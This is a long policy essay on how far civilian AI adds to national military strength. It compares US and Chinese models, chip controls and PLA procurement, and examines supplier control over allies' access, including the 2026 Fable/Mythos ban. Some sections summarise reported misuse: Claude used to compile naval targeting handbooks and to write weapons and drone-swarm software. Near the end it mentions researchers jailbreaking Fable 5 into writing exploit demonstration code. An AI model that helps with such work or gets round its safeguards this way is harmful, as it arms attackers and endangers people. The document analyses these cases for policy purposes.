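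Palantir sells the kind of software it says the country needs, and according to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, it earned a record $903 million from defence in 2025. Because Palantir connects commercial models to military data, it has an obvious reason to stress how little use the models are without that connection. It may still be right, but Karp's complaint about wasted talent makes sense only if the engineers could do useful defence work, so he must think a strong civilian industry is valuable to a state that can redirect it.

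The premise about crises has support inside the Pentagon, where Hegseth ordered new models into use within 30 days. *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (Axios, 2026) similarly treats the use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran as valuable experience, which the Pentagon put at risk by removing the model. On this view, a state's advantage comes from having used AI in operations, which a rival can't gain by downloading a model.

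The weakest premise is the definition, because it leaves out the ability to withstand attack or pressure. Civilian AI can help with this even if no soldier ever touches it. A bank that repairs its software with a commercial model is harder to sabotage, and a company that finds a substitute for an imported metal makes an embargo less painful. Pruet and colleagues note that researchers are already using AI to look for alternatives to rare earths. As a precedent they mention the Haber-Bosch process, which reduced Germany's need for natural saltpetre in explosives. (It also makes fertiliser.)

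Civilian AI gives a state some strategic strength by helping it withstand an embargo, since a government that can't do so may have to give in to whoever imposes it. It is harder to say how much civilian AI helps a state deter or compel others.

### Why conversion is slow

The best-known account of how AI might change military power is *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. He calls AI an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and argues that the effect of such a technology depends mostly on how organisations use it.

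His main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was the world's best operator of battleships, so it wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own, and this changed naval warfare.

In Horowitz's theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much organisational change it requires. Software that sorts drone footage is fairly easy to adopt because it threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones are harder to adopt because they could make expensive aircraft less important and lower the status of the pilots who lead air forces. He points out that the US Navy passed over an armed drone that could have operated in dangerous airspace and chose to fund one that refuels crewed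 aircraft.

American practice in 2026 mostly fits this theory. The uses that spread fastest, such as Maven and GenAI.mil, speed up work that staff already did, while Swarm Forge is still looking for new ways to fight. Richard Danzig similarly told Pruet and colleagues that assimilation matters more than the technology. Another of their interviewees said that leaders have enough information about AI but have "a visceral belief gap", which more direct experience might close.

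Horowitz also asks how long the first country to adopt military AI would keep its lead. If the military uses closely resemble civilian ones, the lead should be short, because companies in many countries will copy the technology and sell it. The lead should last longer if the important uses are purely military. For instance, software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian counterpart, and an army has to protect its systems against deception that a shop would never face. Very high computing costs would favour rich states.

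This gives the sceptics a better argument than their definition does. Strength is relative, so if every state can rent or download similar models, all of them may become more capable without any gaining an advantage. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won the Battle of France largely because it combined them better.

But Horowitz also writes that no country can keep military superiority for long without an economic base. He was writing about narrow AI, at a time when surveys found that only half of AI researchers expected a machine to write a best-selling book by 2049. AI has developed much faster than researchers expected, but his argument about organisations does not depend on its pace.

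### The example of electricity

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) make the strongest case for counting civilian AI as strategic strength. They argue that general-purpose technologies have broad effects on armed forces, and that these effects arrive late and come partly through the wider economy. They test this argument against the history of electricity.

Electricity changed war through telephones, radio, searchlights and the systems that aimed a battleship's guns. It also allowed factories to mass-produce weapons. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. People had at first expected electric weapons, which never appeared. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up distant ammunition stores.

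Ding calls economic power the most fungible kind of power, meaning the easiest to turn into other kinds. Tanks are useful for little except fighting, but a country with a productive economy can build tanks, pay allies or outlast an embargo.

The military effects of electricity took decades to appear. Inventors produced the first practical dynamos in the 1860s, but the leading armed forces did not use the main electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority over their ships.

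Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military trained scientists, sponsored research and subsidised companies to advance electrification, and it became very good at electric mines. But the country had no leading electrical company and too few skilled people. In 1914 the Germans read Russian marching orders before the Battle of Tannenberg, where they captured 100,000 men. Russia had also bought important components such as high-voltage transformers abroad, and its industry could not replace them when the war cut off imports.

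General backwardness might explain all this, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which need a small group of specialists and have few civilian uses. Russia did much better there. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the weak civilian electrical industry was what held the army back.

This is good evidence that a military can't field a general-purpose technology widely without a civilian base. But it is only one comparison, and a poor country can more easily crew 18 submarines than train signallers for a whole army, whatever its electrical industry is like. AI also differs from electricity in that a state with few engineers can rent a foreign model immediately, although it may lose access during a war, as Russia did with its transformers.

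Ding and Dafoe agree with the sceptics about delay. They write that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its main military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s. Their evidence therefore supports a claim about which states will be strong later, but not the claim that civilian AI already makes a state much stronger. It also suggests that a state which neglects its civilian industry to field military AI quickly may end up with a few good systems and no industrial base to support them.

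The political scientist Daniel Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to narrow the gaps between states, and Horowitz thinks this may happen if military AI stays close to civilian AI. Ding and Dafoe disagree, arguing that buying a piece of a technology, such as one dynamo, is different from adopting it widely. They expect the advantage to go to armed forces that can draw on many ordinary AI engineers, who they think matter more for this purpose than a few star researchers.

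### What civilian models did in 2026

Mythos became very good at cyber operations without special training. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise that a civilian model does nothing by itself. Converting a civilian model to this use takes little time because it already writes working code, which is what attackers and defenders need. People still have to choose the targets or install the repairs.

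Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes other operations that the company had stopped since December 2025. In one, an Iran-linked user used Claude to help collect and analyse public information about American naval forces in the region. The results included lists of personnel taken from photo captions, identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, and known flaws in ships' equipment. The user turned the material into "targeting handbooks". Experts told CBS News that AI makes such work easier than ever (*AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, 2026).

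The user needed neither a classified network nor a defence contractor, so this conversion did not take years. But Schuler (2026), in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, notes that much of the information was already public and that Anthropic did not say which ships or bases the user had studied. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), it is unclear whether any Iranian operation used the results. A warship travelling at 20 knots covers 480 nautical miles in a day, so a day-old position is of little use to a missile crew. The handbooks would be more useful against ships in port and fixed bases. The case shows that a civilian model can produce military output quickly, but not yet that the output made Iran stronger.

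Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop weapons:

| Where the users were | What they worked on | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles | Fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| Russia | A swarm of attack drones that could choose targets | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Built 12 versions and simulated attacks on 12 targets in Taiwan |
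| China | An anti-torpedo system | Wrote a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |

In Yemen, the users gave several copies of Claude different roles, such as programmer and reviewer, and used them in place of human software engineers. Within hours of the failed test, they asked Claude what had gone wrong. In all four cases, according to Anthropic, the users already had the expertise and the hardware. AI did the work of programmers, but the users still needed rocket motors and somewhere to test them.

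Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that a Russian espionage operation had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and its AI agents automatically rebuilt hacking tools that security software had detected. Having drone designs stolen this way is a real loss for a rival, although Anthropic could not see whether Russian forces used them.

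Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social-media posts and to choose people for questioning or closer monitoring. They could start quickly because they already had the data, the staff and the power to act on the results. How long it takes a government to turn civilian AI into strategic strength thus depends heavily on what it has in place beforehand.

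All these accounts come from Anthropic, which chose its most notable cases and benefits from appearing powerful and vigilant. Still, the weapons and espionage cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos or Fable, so these cases probably understate what a determined state could do with the best civilian AI.

Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, points out that Claude, which the American military used in its attack on Iran, can also help write a marketing email. Citing The Wall Street Journal, she reports that Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to CBS News, an internal Pentagon memorandum hinted at further uses in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

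Defence and intelligence agencies began working with Claude in 2024, so it took about two years for a commercial product to be used in war. That is much faster than the adoption of electricity, at least for intelligence analysis, but far too slow for a government that starts when a crisis begins. It also required cleared staff, classified networks and an integrator, as the sceptics would expect.

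The war is also a problem for the sceptics. If only the power to deter or compel counts as strength, much of the AI that the United States used in Iran does not count either, because Iran did not give in. Anyone who still counts Maven because it might work better against another opponent is counting potential, and needs to explain why the potential of a civilian model should be ignored.

### Restricting a civilian product

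Governments already treat some civilian models as strategic goods, as the United States did when it briefly barred foreigners from using Mythos. This shows that officials think a model could help an adversary, but they might be wrong. Governments have often restricted technologies out of caution, and a brief ban is weak evidence of a model's strategic value.

The power to restrict a model is more important. If a foreign country's banks and power companies rely on an American model to find flaws in their software, Washington can threaten to withdraw it during a dispute over trade or troops. It would then be using a civilian product to compel another state. The threat works only against a country that depends on the model and has no good substitute, so it is usually more effective against allies than rivals. Each use also weakens the threat, because customers start looking for other suppliers.

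### How much strength, and how soon

The weaker versions of the sceptical argument hold up much better than the strong one. Civilian AI is often latent strength, which a state can use only after converting it. It may be slow, because its largest effects come through the economy. It is nearly always conditional on something else, such as data, factories or a supplier's consent. How much these limits matter depends on the function:

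| Function | Time before civilian AI could add strength | What the state also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Days to months | Engineers who can install the repairs |
| Studying foreign forces from public information | Days to weeks | Forces able to act on the results |
| Putting pressure on countries that depend on a model | Immediate | Legal control over the supplier |
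| Analysing secret intelligence | About two years | Classified networks, organised data and trained analysts |
| Developing weapons | Months for software, years for production | Weapons engineers, test sites and factories |
| Changing how forces fight | Probably ten years or more | Commanders willing to give up older methods |
| Raising military production | Possibly decades | A broad industrial base |

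These estimates are rough. The two-year estimate for intelligence comes from a single American case, and a second state could learn from it and go faster. The estimate of decades for production comes from electricity, and AI that designs or runs factories could shorten that time considerably.

The sceptics are mostly right about sudden conventional attacks. A neighbour that expects to seize an island in a week won't be deterred by the defender's AI start-ups, however good they are, unless the defender's drones and radar already use their products. But the sceptics are mostly wrong about cyber defence, because civilian companies own much of what an adversary would attack and can protect it with the same models they use for everything else.

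Civilian AI chips count for more in a longer war, because putting them to military use takes time. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure of this delay called Compute Mobilization Latency, the time from a government's decision to use a country's computers for a national purpose until they are ready. Suppose country A has a million AI chips in civilian data centres and needs 200 days to put them to military use, roughly the time it took to add ChatGPT to the Pentagon's portal. Country B has only 100,000 chips, but its armed forces already use them all. After 30 days, B has done three million chip-days of military work and A has done none. A catches up at about day 222 and is far ahead after two years.

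| Length of the war | Country A, in millions of chip-days | Country B, in millions of chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 3 |
| 200 days | 0 | 20 |
| 222 days | 22 | 22 |
| 730 days | 530 | 73 |

Chip-days are a crude measure, and A might lose the war before its computers are ready. But B's leaders must decide whether to attack without knowing how long the war will last. A's civilian chips won't deter them if they are confident of winning within a month, but may well do so if they think A could hold out for a year, even though A's military has never used the chips. A can make deterrence more likely by building up supplies and repairing its networks, since anything that helps it survive the first 200 days also makes its latent strength more believable.

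A can also reduce the 200 days. It could sign contracts with its AI companies now, agree on permitted uses and clear some of their engineers to handle secret data. Once a year, it could order one company to run a real military task on a classified network and measure how long it takes. If it takes two weeks, the country's civilian AI is a usable reserve. If the company's lawyers are still negotiating after six months, planners should leave civilian AI out of any plan for a short war.

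## Comparing the military AI of two countries

Planners don't know how many chips a rival has or how long it needs to put them to military use, so they have to estimate its strength from scattered public evidence. One workable method is to go through seven measures, roughly following the steps by which a model becomes useful to an army. Each measure misses something important, and a government or company can inflate any of them.

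| Measure | What it misses | How to inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Best available models | Whether the armed forces use them | Publish only the tests on which a model does well |
| Computing power | How much of it the military can use | Announce data centres that nobody has built |
| Time from release to fielding | How many people use the model, and for what | Count the first installation as fielding |
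| Operational data | Whether it resembles the next war | Count hours of video that nobody has sorted |
| Trained users | What they do with the tool | Order staff to log in |
| Security of supply | Foreign parts deep inside a domestic product | Put a domestic label on it |
| Results in exercises or war | How a different opponent would respond | Script the exercise |

### The gap between the best models

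The United States has better AI models than China. In the longest record of the gap, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The data end at about the end of 2025.

Later estimates depend heavily on who chose the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared its own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with those DeepSeek had published. CAISI did similar work on another Chinese model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

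| Chinese model | Who tested it | American models it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, all subjects | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

CAISI's results are more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance and kept one of them unpublished. Easy tests also hide differences between models. DeepSeek V4 scored 96 percent on school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On the unpublished test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, but a percentage like this doesn't show how far behind China is on hard tasks.

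A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on cyber tasks, but Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in the meantime. Mythos scored 57 percent on a test of writing exploits, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, led some people to conclude that the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi beat the leading public American models at front-end coding, or programming the part of a website that users see. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot had published, but beat the newer Fable 5 on only 12.

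A week later, British and American government testers found a much wider gap in cyber operations. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi completed 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It took over the whole network once in ten attempts. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. These results, rather than the ones about websites, are relevant to a planner worried about attacks on the electricity grid.

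The gap had been narrowing until the summer but may now be widening again. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten and Washington cracks down on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

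### Computing power and chip controls

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and other large Chinese companies, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries, but it shows the disadvantage that some of the best Chinese laboratories face. Publishing their models helps them overcome it. According to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), wide use of Chinese open models leads to improvements and then to more use, which keeps the laboratories close to the frontier despite the shortage of chips. Developers have made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, for example.

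The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them from data centres in other countries. To close this gap, BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, issued a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, because BIS suspects that some would end up in China. Data centres that already serve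 Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

The rule could slow Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad, but it will have much less direct effect on the PLA, because military units often need few chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025, about 2 percent of the new threshold, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on infrared and electromagnetic modelling. They found hundreds of requests for American-designed chips from 2023 to 2026, although the requests do not show that the chips arrived. This finding contrasts with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the PLA "simply can't rely" on such chips.

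McFaul and Bresnick argue that controls also hamper the PLA indirectly, by slowing the civilian laboratories whose models it uses. This is plausible, but the effect takes time and doesn't extend to models the PLA has already downloaded. If the new rule delays a model due in mid-2027, and the PLA needs a year to field it, the delay won't affect Chinese forces until mid-2028.

American policy has also been inconsistent. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that none had received any, because Beijing was steering them towards Chinese suppliers. Beijing apparently accepts weaker chips now to secure a supply that Washington can't cut off.

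### What the Chinese military is trying to field

Chinese doctrine gives AI a large role. The PLA describes its modernisation as a progression from mechanisation, which added machines, through "informatisation", which added networks, to "intelligentisation", which adds AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* notes that Beijing officially made intelligentisation part of its plan to modernise the PLA by 2035. The PLA wants to paralyse an opponent by striking the sensors, communication links and command posts that connect its forces, and to use AI to find the weakest of these targets.

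Procurement notices show how the PLA is trying to do this. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of its unclassified requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines, predict political unrest from news and social media, and control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA is trying many ideas quickly and expects some to fail.

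Chinese military notices often mention civilian AI models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. In August 2025, one unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Another notice was for a system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, China's military could keep using them even if it had a dispute with the company like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

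There is reasonable evidence that the PLA starts trials quickly. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek. If the contract had the usual deadline of three to six months, the supplier would have delivered five to eight months after R1 came out. But the Pentagon was about as fast. It added ChatGPT to its portal, which was open to three million people, in just under seven months.

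A good deal of evidence also points against a Chinese advantage in fielding. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the requests led to a working system that units adopted. Many notices required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out some of the newest companies. Another study of PLA purchases, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, identified 1,560 organisations that won AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and defence research institutions made up eleven of the top fifteen contract winners, and China's defence conglomerates have historically struggled with this kind of technology.

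The PLA also wants decision-support systems partly because it doesn't trust the judgement of its own officers. If that distrust is justified, those officers will be worse at noticing when the software is wrong.

On this evidence, China may well begin experiments faster than the United States, but nobody has shown that it moves from experiment to regular use any faster. Follow-up contracts would be better evidence than first requests, because a unit that pays for user training, repairs or 500 more copies probably has a system that works.

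### Data, users, supply and results

The United States has much more operational data than China, because its forces have used AI in several wars, including the one with Iran. China has not fought a major war since 1979. That data would be less of an advantage in a war at sea, since images of Iranian warehouses are of little use for finding ships near Taiwan. Comparing the two countries therefore requires knowing how much of each side's data comes from where it is likely to fight and from the kind of opponent it is likely to face.

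The Pentagon publishes counts of its AI users, though some of that use may be shallow. The PLA publishes no comparable count, so an analyst should record its number of trained users as unknown rather than low.

The two countries have different supply weaknesses. The Pentagon can get the best chips, but it took more than half a year to replace one model supplier. The Cipher Brief adds that OpenAI's contract provides its models only through the cloud, so troops could lose them if an enemy cut the connection, as Chinese doctrine recommends. The US Army's project to build AI that works without a connection is at an early stage. China can keep copies of its open-weight models but has trouble getting chips. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found that organisations linked to the PLA sought and used Huawei's chips, but Reuters could not confirm how far they had moved away from American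 ones.

Of the United States and China, only the United States has recent results from using military AI in war, and in Iran those results did not bring political success. The public evidence of China's military AI comes mostly from displays. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes the September 2025 parade in Beijing, which featured underwater drones and uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted jets. The aircraft's appearance in a parade does not show whether their software works under jamming.

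### When a lead in models disappears

A lead in AI models helps a military only if the lead is longer than the extra time that military needs, compared with its rival, to field them. Suppose country A's models are seven months ahead of country B's, but A's military takes 24 months to field a model and B's takes 12. If A's laboratory releases a model at month 0, A's military has it at month 24. B gets an equally good model at month 7 and fields it at month 19, five months before A.

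B keeps this advantage as long as A's lead and both countries' delays stay the same. At any moment, A's soldiers are using models that its laboratories released 24 months earlier, while B's soldiers are using the equivalent of models that A released 19 months earlier. A can field equivalent models first by lengthening its lead to more than 12 months or by cutting its own delay to less than 19 months.

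| A's lead in models | A's time to field | B's time to field | Who fields first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 12 months | B, by 5 months |
| 14 months | 24 months | 12 months | A, by 2 months |
| 7 months | 18 months | 12 months | A, by 1 month |
| 7 months | 7 months | 12 months | A, by 12 months |

The last row uses roughly the time the Pentagon took to add ChatGPT to its portal. If the Pentagon could field every model that fast, including those for classified work, China would have to field models almost immediately to keep up.

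Fielding happens over time, but the calculation treats it as a single date. B might have 200 people using the model at month 19, while A has 200,000 at month 24. An analyst should first choose a level of use, such as half of all intelligence staff using the model every week, and then estimate when each side will reach it.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Nobody outside the two governments knows how long each military takes to field a model. If the American lead in models is between four and 14 months, as in Epoch AI's record, and each military needs between six and 24 months to field a model, China could field equal capability anywhere from 14 months before the United States to 32 months after it. Fielding times account for 36 of the 46 months in that range, and the lead in models accounts for the other ten. Better information about fielding would therefore reduce the uncertainty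 far more than better information about the gap between models, which is the main subject of public debate.

Secrecy makes that information hard to get. Probasco and colleagues saw only unclassified notices, many of them aimed at companies outside the traditional defence industry, so their sample probably contains too many small experiments and too few large programmes. The notices are no longer available online, so the work will be harder to check or update. The gap between the two countries' models is also less certain than the tests suggest. Carlos Perez, a security executive, told The Cipher Brief that China has models the public can't see. American laboratories also keep back some of their best models, so the true gap may be smaller or larger.

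Officials on each side have reasons to overstate the other's strength. An American official who wants a larger budget, faster procurement or stricter chip controls has a better case if China is close behind. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that China had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024. Independent tests broadly support this, but the Pentagon had reason to emphasise it either way. A Chinese officer who wants money for AI can likewise point to Maven and the war in Iran. Officials are also more likely to lose their jobs for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, although the United States was ahead.

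The same governments sometimes have reasons to boast. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could have good discussions with Beijing about AI "because we are in the lead". An analyst therefore can't correct for bias by always lowering estimates of the rival's strength, and has to consider what each speaker wanted from the audience. Admissions that embarrass the speaker, such as the PLA newspaper's 2019 complaint that civilian participation in military programmes was stalling, deserve the most weight.

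## Which AI systems a supplier lets its allies have

The American lead in AI models strengthens an ally only if the ally can use those models. The brief American ban on foreign use of Mythos in June 2026 showed how suddenly an ally can lose access to them. An ally that relies on American models needs to know what can change after it signs the contract, and who can change it.

### What a supplier controls after the sale

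*America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same hosted American systems. The provider would still control their performance, tools, updates and monitoring, and could end the service. Anthropic used all these powers in 2026 with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable, the version on general sale, has much stricter safeguards.

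| What the supplier controls | What Anthropic did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version | Sold Fable to the public and reserved Mythos for approved organisations |
| Safeguards | Made Fable 5 pass blocked requests about hacking to an older model |
| Tools | Let companies scan their own code with Mythos but not question it directly |
| Timing | Gave Mythos Preview to the American and British governments before other allies |
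| Monitoring | Kept the data of Fable and Mythos customers for 30 days |
| Updates | Added a stricter filter to Fable 5 without changing its name |
| Withdrawal | Switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer |

Monitoring matters more to a defence ministry than to most customers. A ministry that uses a hosted model to search the national electricity grid for flaws may leave a list of the grid's weak points on the supplier's computers. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities can compel American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*). Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the stored data on the customer's infrastructure, which should reduce this exposure.

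Governments have long sold weaker versions of their weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union supplied Arab states with a MiG-23 fighter that had the radar of the older MiG-21, so it could not fire the longer-range missiles that Soviet pilots used. An ally that relies on a hosted AI model has less assurance than the buyer of an export aircraft, who can inspect the aircraft and expect it to fly the same way a year later. A seller that withholds spare parts may take weeks or months to ground a fleet, but the supplier of a hosted model can cut off access in an evening.

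India depends on France in a different way for its Rafale jets. According to Gupta, France withheld the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare equipment. India therefore can't make any substantial change, including fitting its own weapons, without French permission. The user of a hosted AI model can't change the model's inner workings either, and also can't stop the supplier from changing them.

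### Company decisions and government orders

Some suppliers have denied service to military customers without any government telling them to. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives towards Russian warships in Crimea lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the satellite network, had decided not to activate it in that area.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it acted after its own review supported parts of the report. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings within days of the article. A customer that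 moves its data to another company this way can't take a hosted model with it.

In other cases the company acts on its government's wishes. During the 2026 war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the conflict zone indefinitely at the White House's request. Such a request has no legal force, but a company that hopes for government contracts has good reason to agree.

The difference determines whom the customer has to persuade. Ukraine could appeal to Musk, but a newspaper that wanted Planet Labs' images had to persuade the White House as well. When the government issues a legal order, the supplier's goodwill makes little difference. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their service. The promise is worth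 having, but a lawsuit would not restore service until a judge suspended the order.

### From the first release to the ban

Anthropic itself chose to restrict Mythos at first because it feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. On April 7 it gave Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and cybersecurity companies through a programme called Project Glasswing (Nolan 2026, Fortune). The American and British governments also got access, as did about 50 organisations, most of them American.

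On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It required each of them to meet its security conditions first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members reportedly included NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and organisations from France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and other countries.

In an executive order signed the same day, President Trump asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft, which Trump had shelved in May, reportedly allowed 90 days. The process is voluntary, but RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models it covers, and that the US government sees them before any other country does.

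Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed it to suspend access to both for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had barred only foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The wider shutdown may have helped the allies, since American customers then also wanted the ban to end. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access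 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). If suppliers install such controls, the next order could cut off allies while Americans keep their access.

The ban ended in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to some American organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again.

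Washington gained from the settlement. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff, computing power and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Allied governments got less than Anthropic had offered them on June 2.

On June 26, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a preview for partners that the US government had approved. The administration had asked for this limit but had not formally ordered it. OpenAI planned a wider release over the following weeks and said it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default".

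### What the summits did about it

G7 leaders met in France while the ban was in force and had lunch with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The German Marshall Fund reports that the executives asked for an American-led coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, including rules on access. According to RUSI, the meeting did not cover the directive and settled nothing. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, reports that leaders did raise access to models on the sidelines.

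Before NATO's leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, citing Politico, reported that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly. A former head of NATO cyber policy said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, planned to send nobody.

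The European Union negotiated access to Mythos for ENISA in early June. But in July a European Commission spokesman said the bloc hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting the model, and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*).

### Whether the restrictions were justified

The government feared that users could jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick later said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

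Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. The company gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them, including China's Kimi K2.7, produced the demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. The company also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong.

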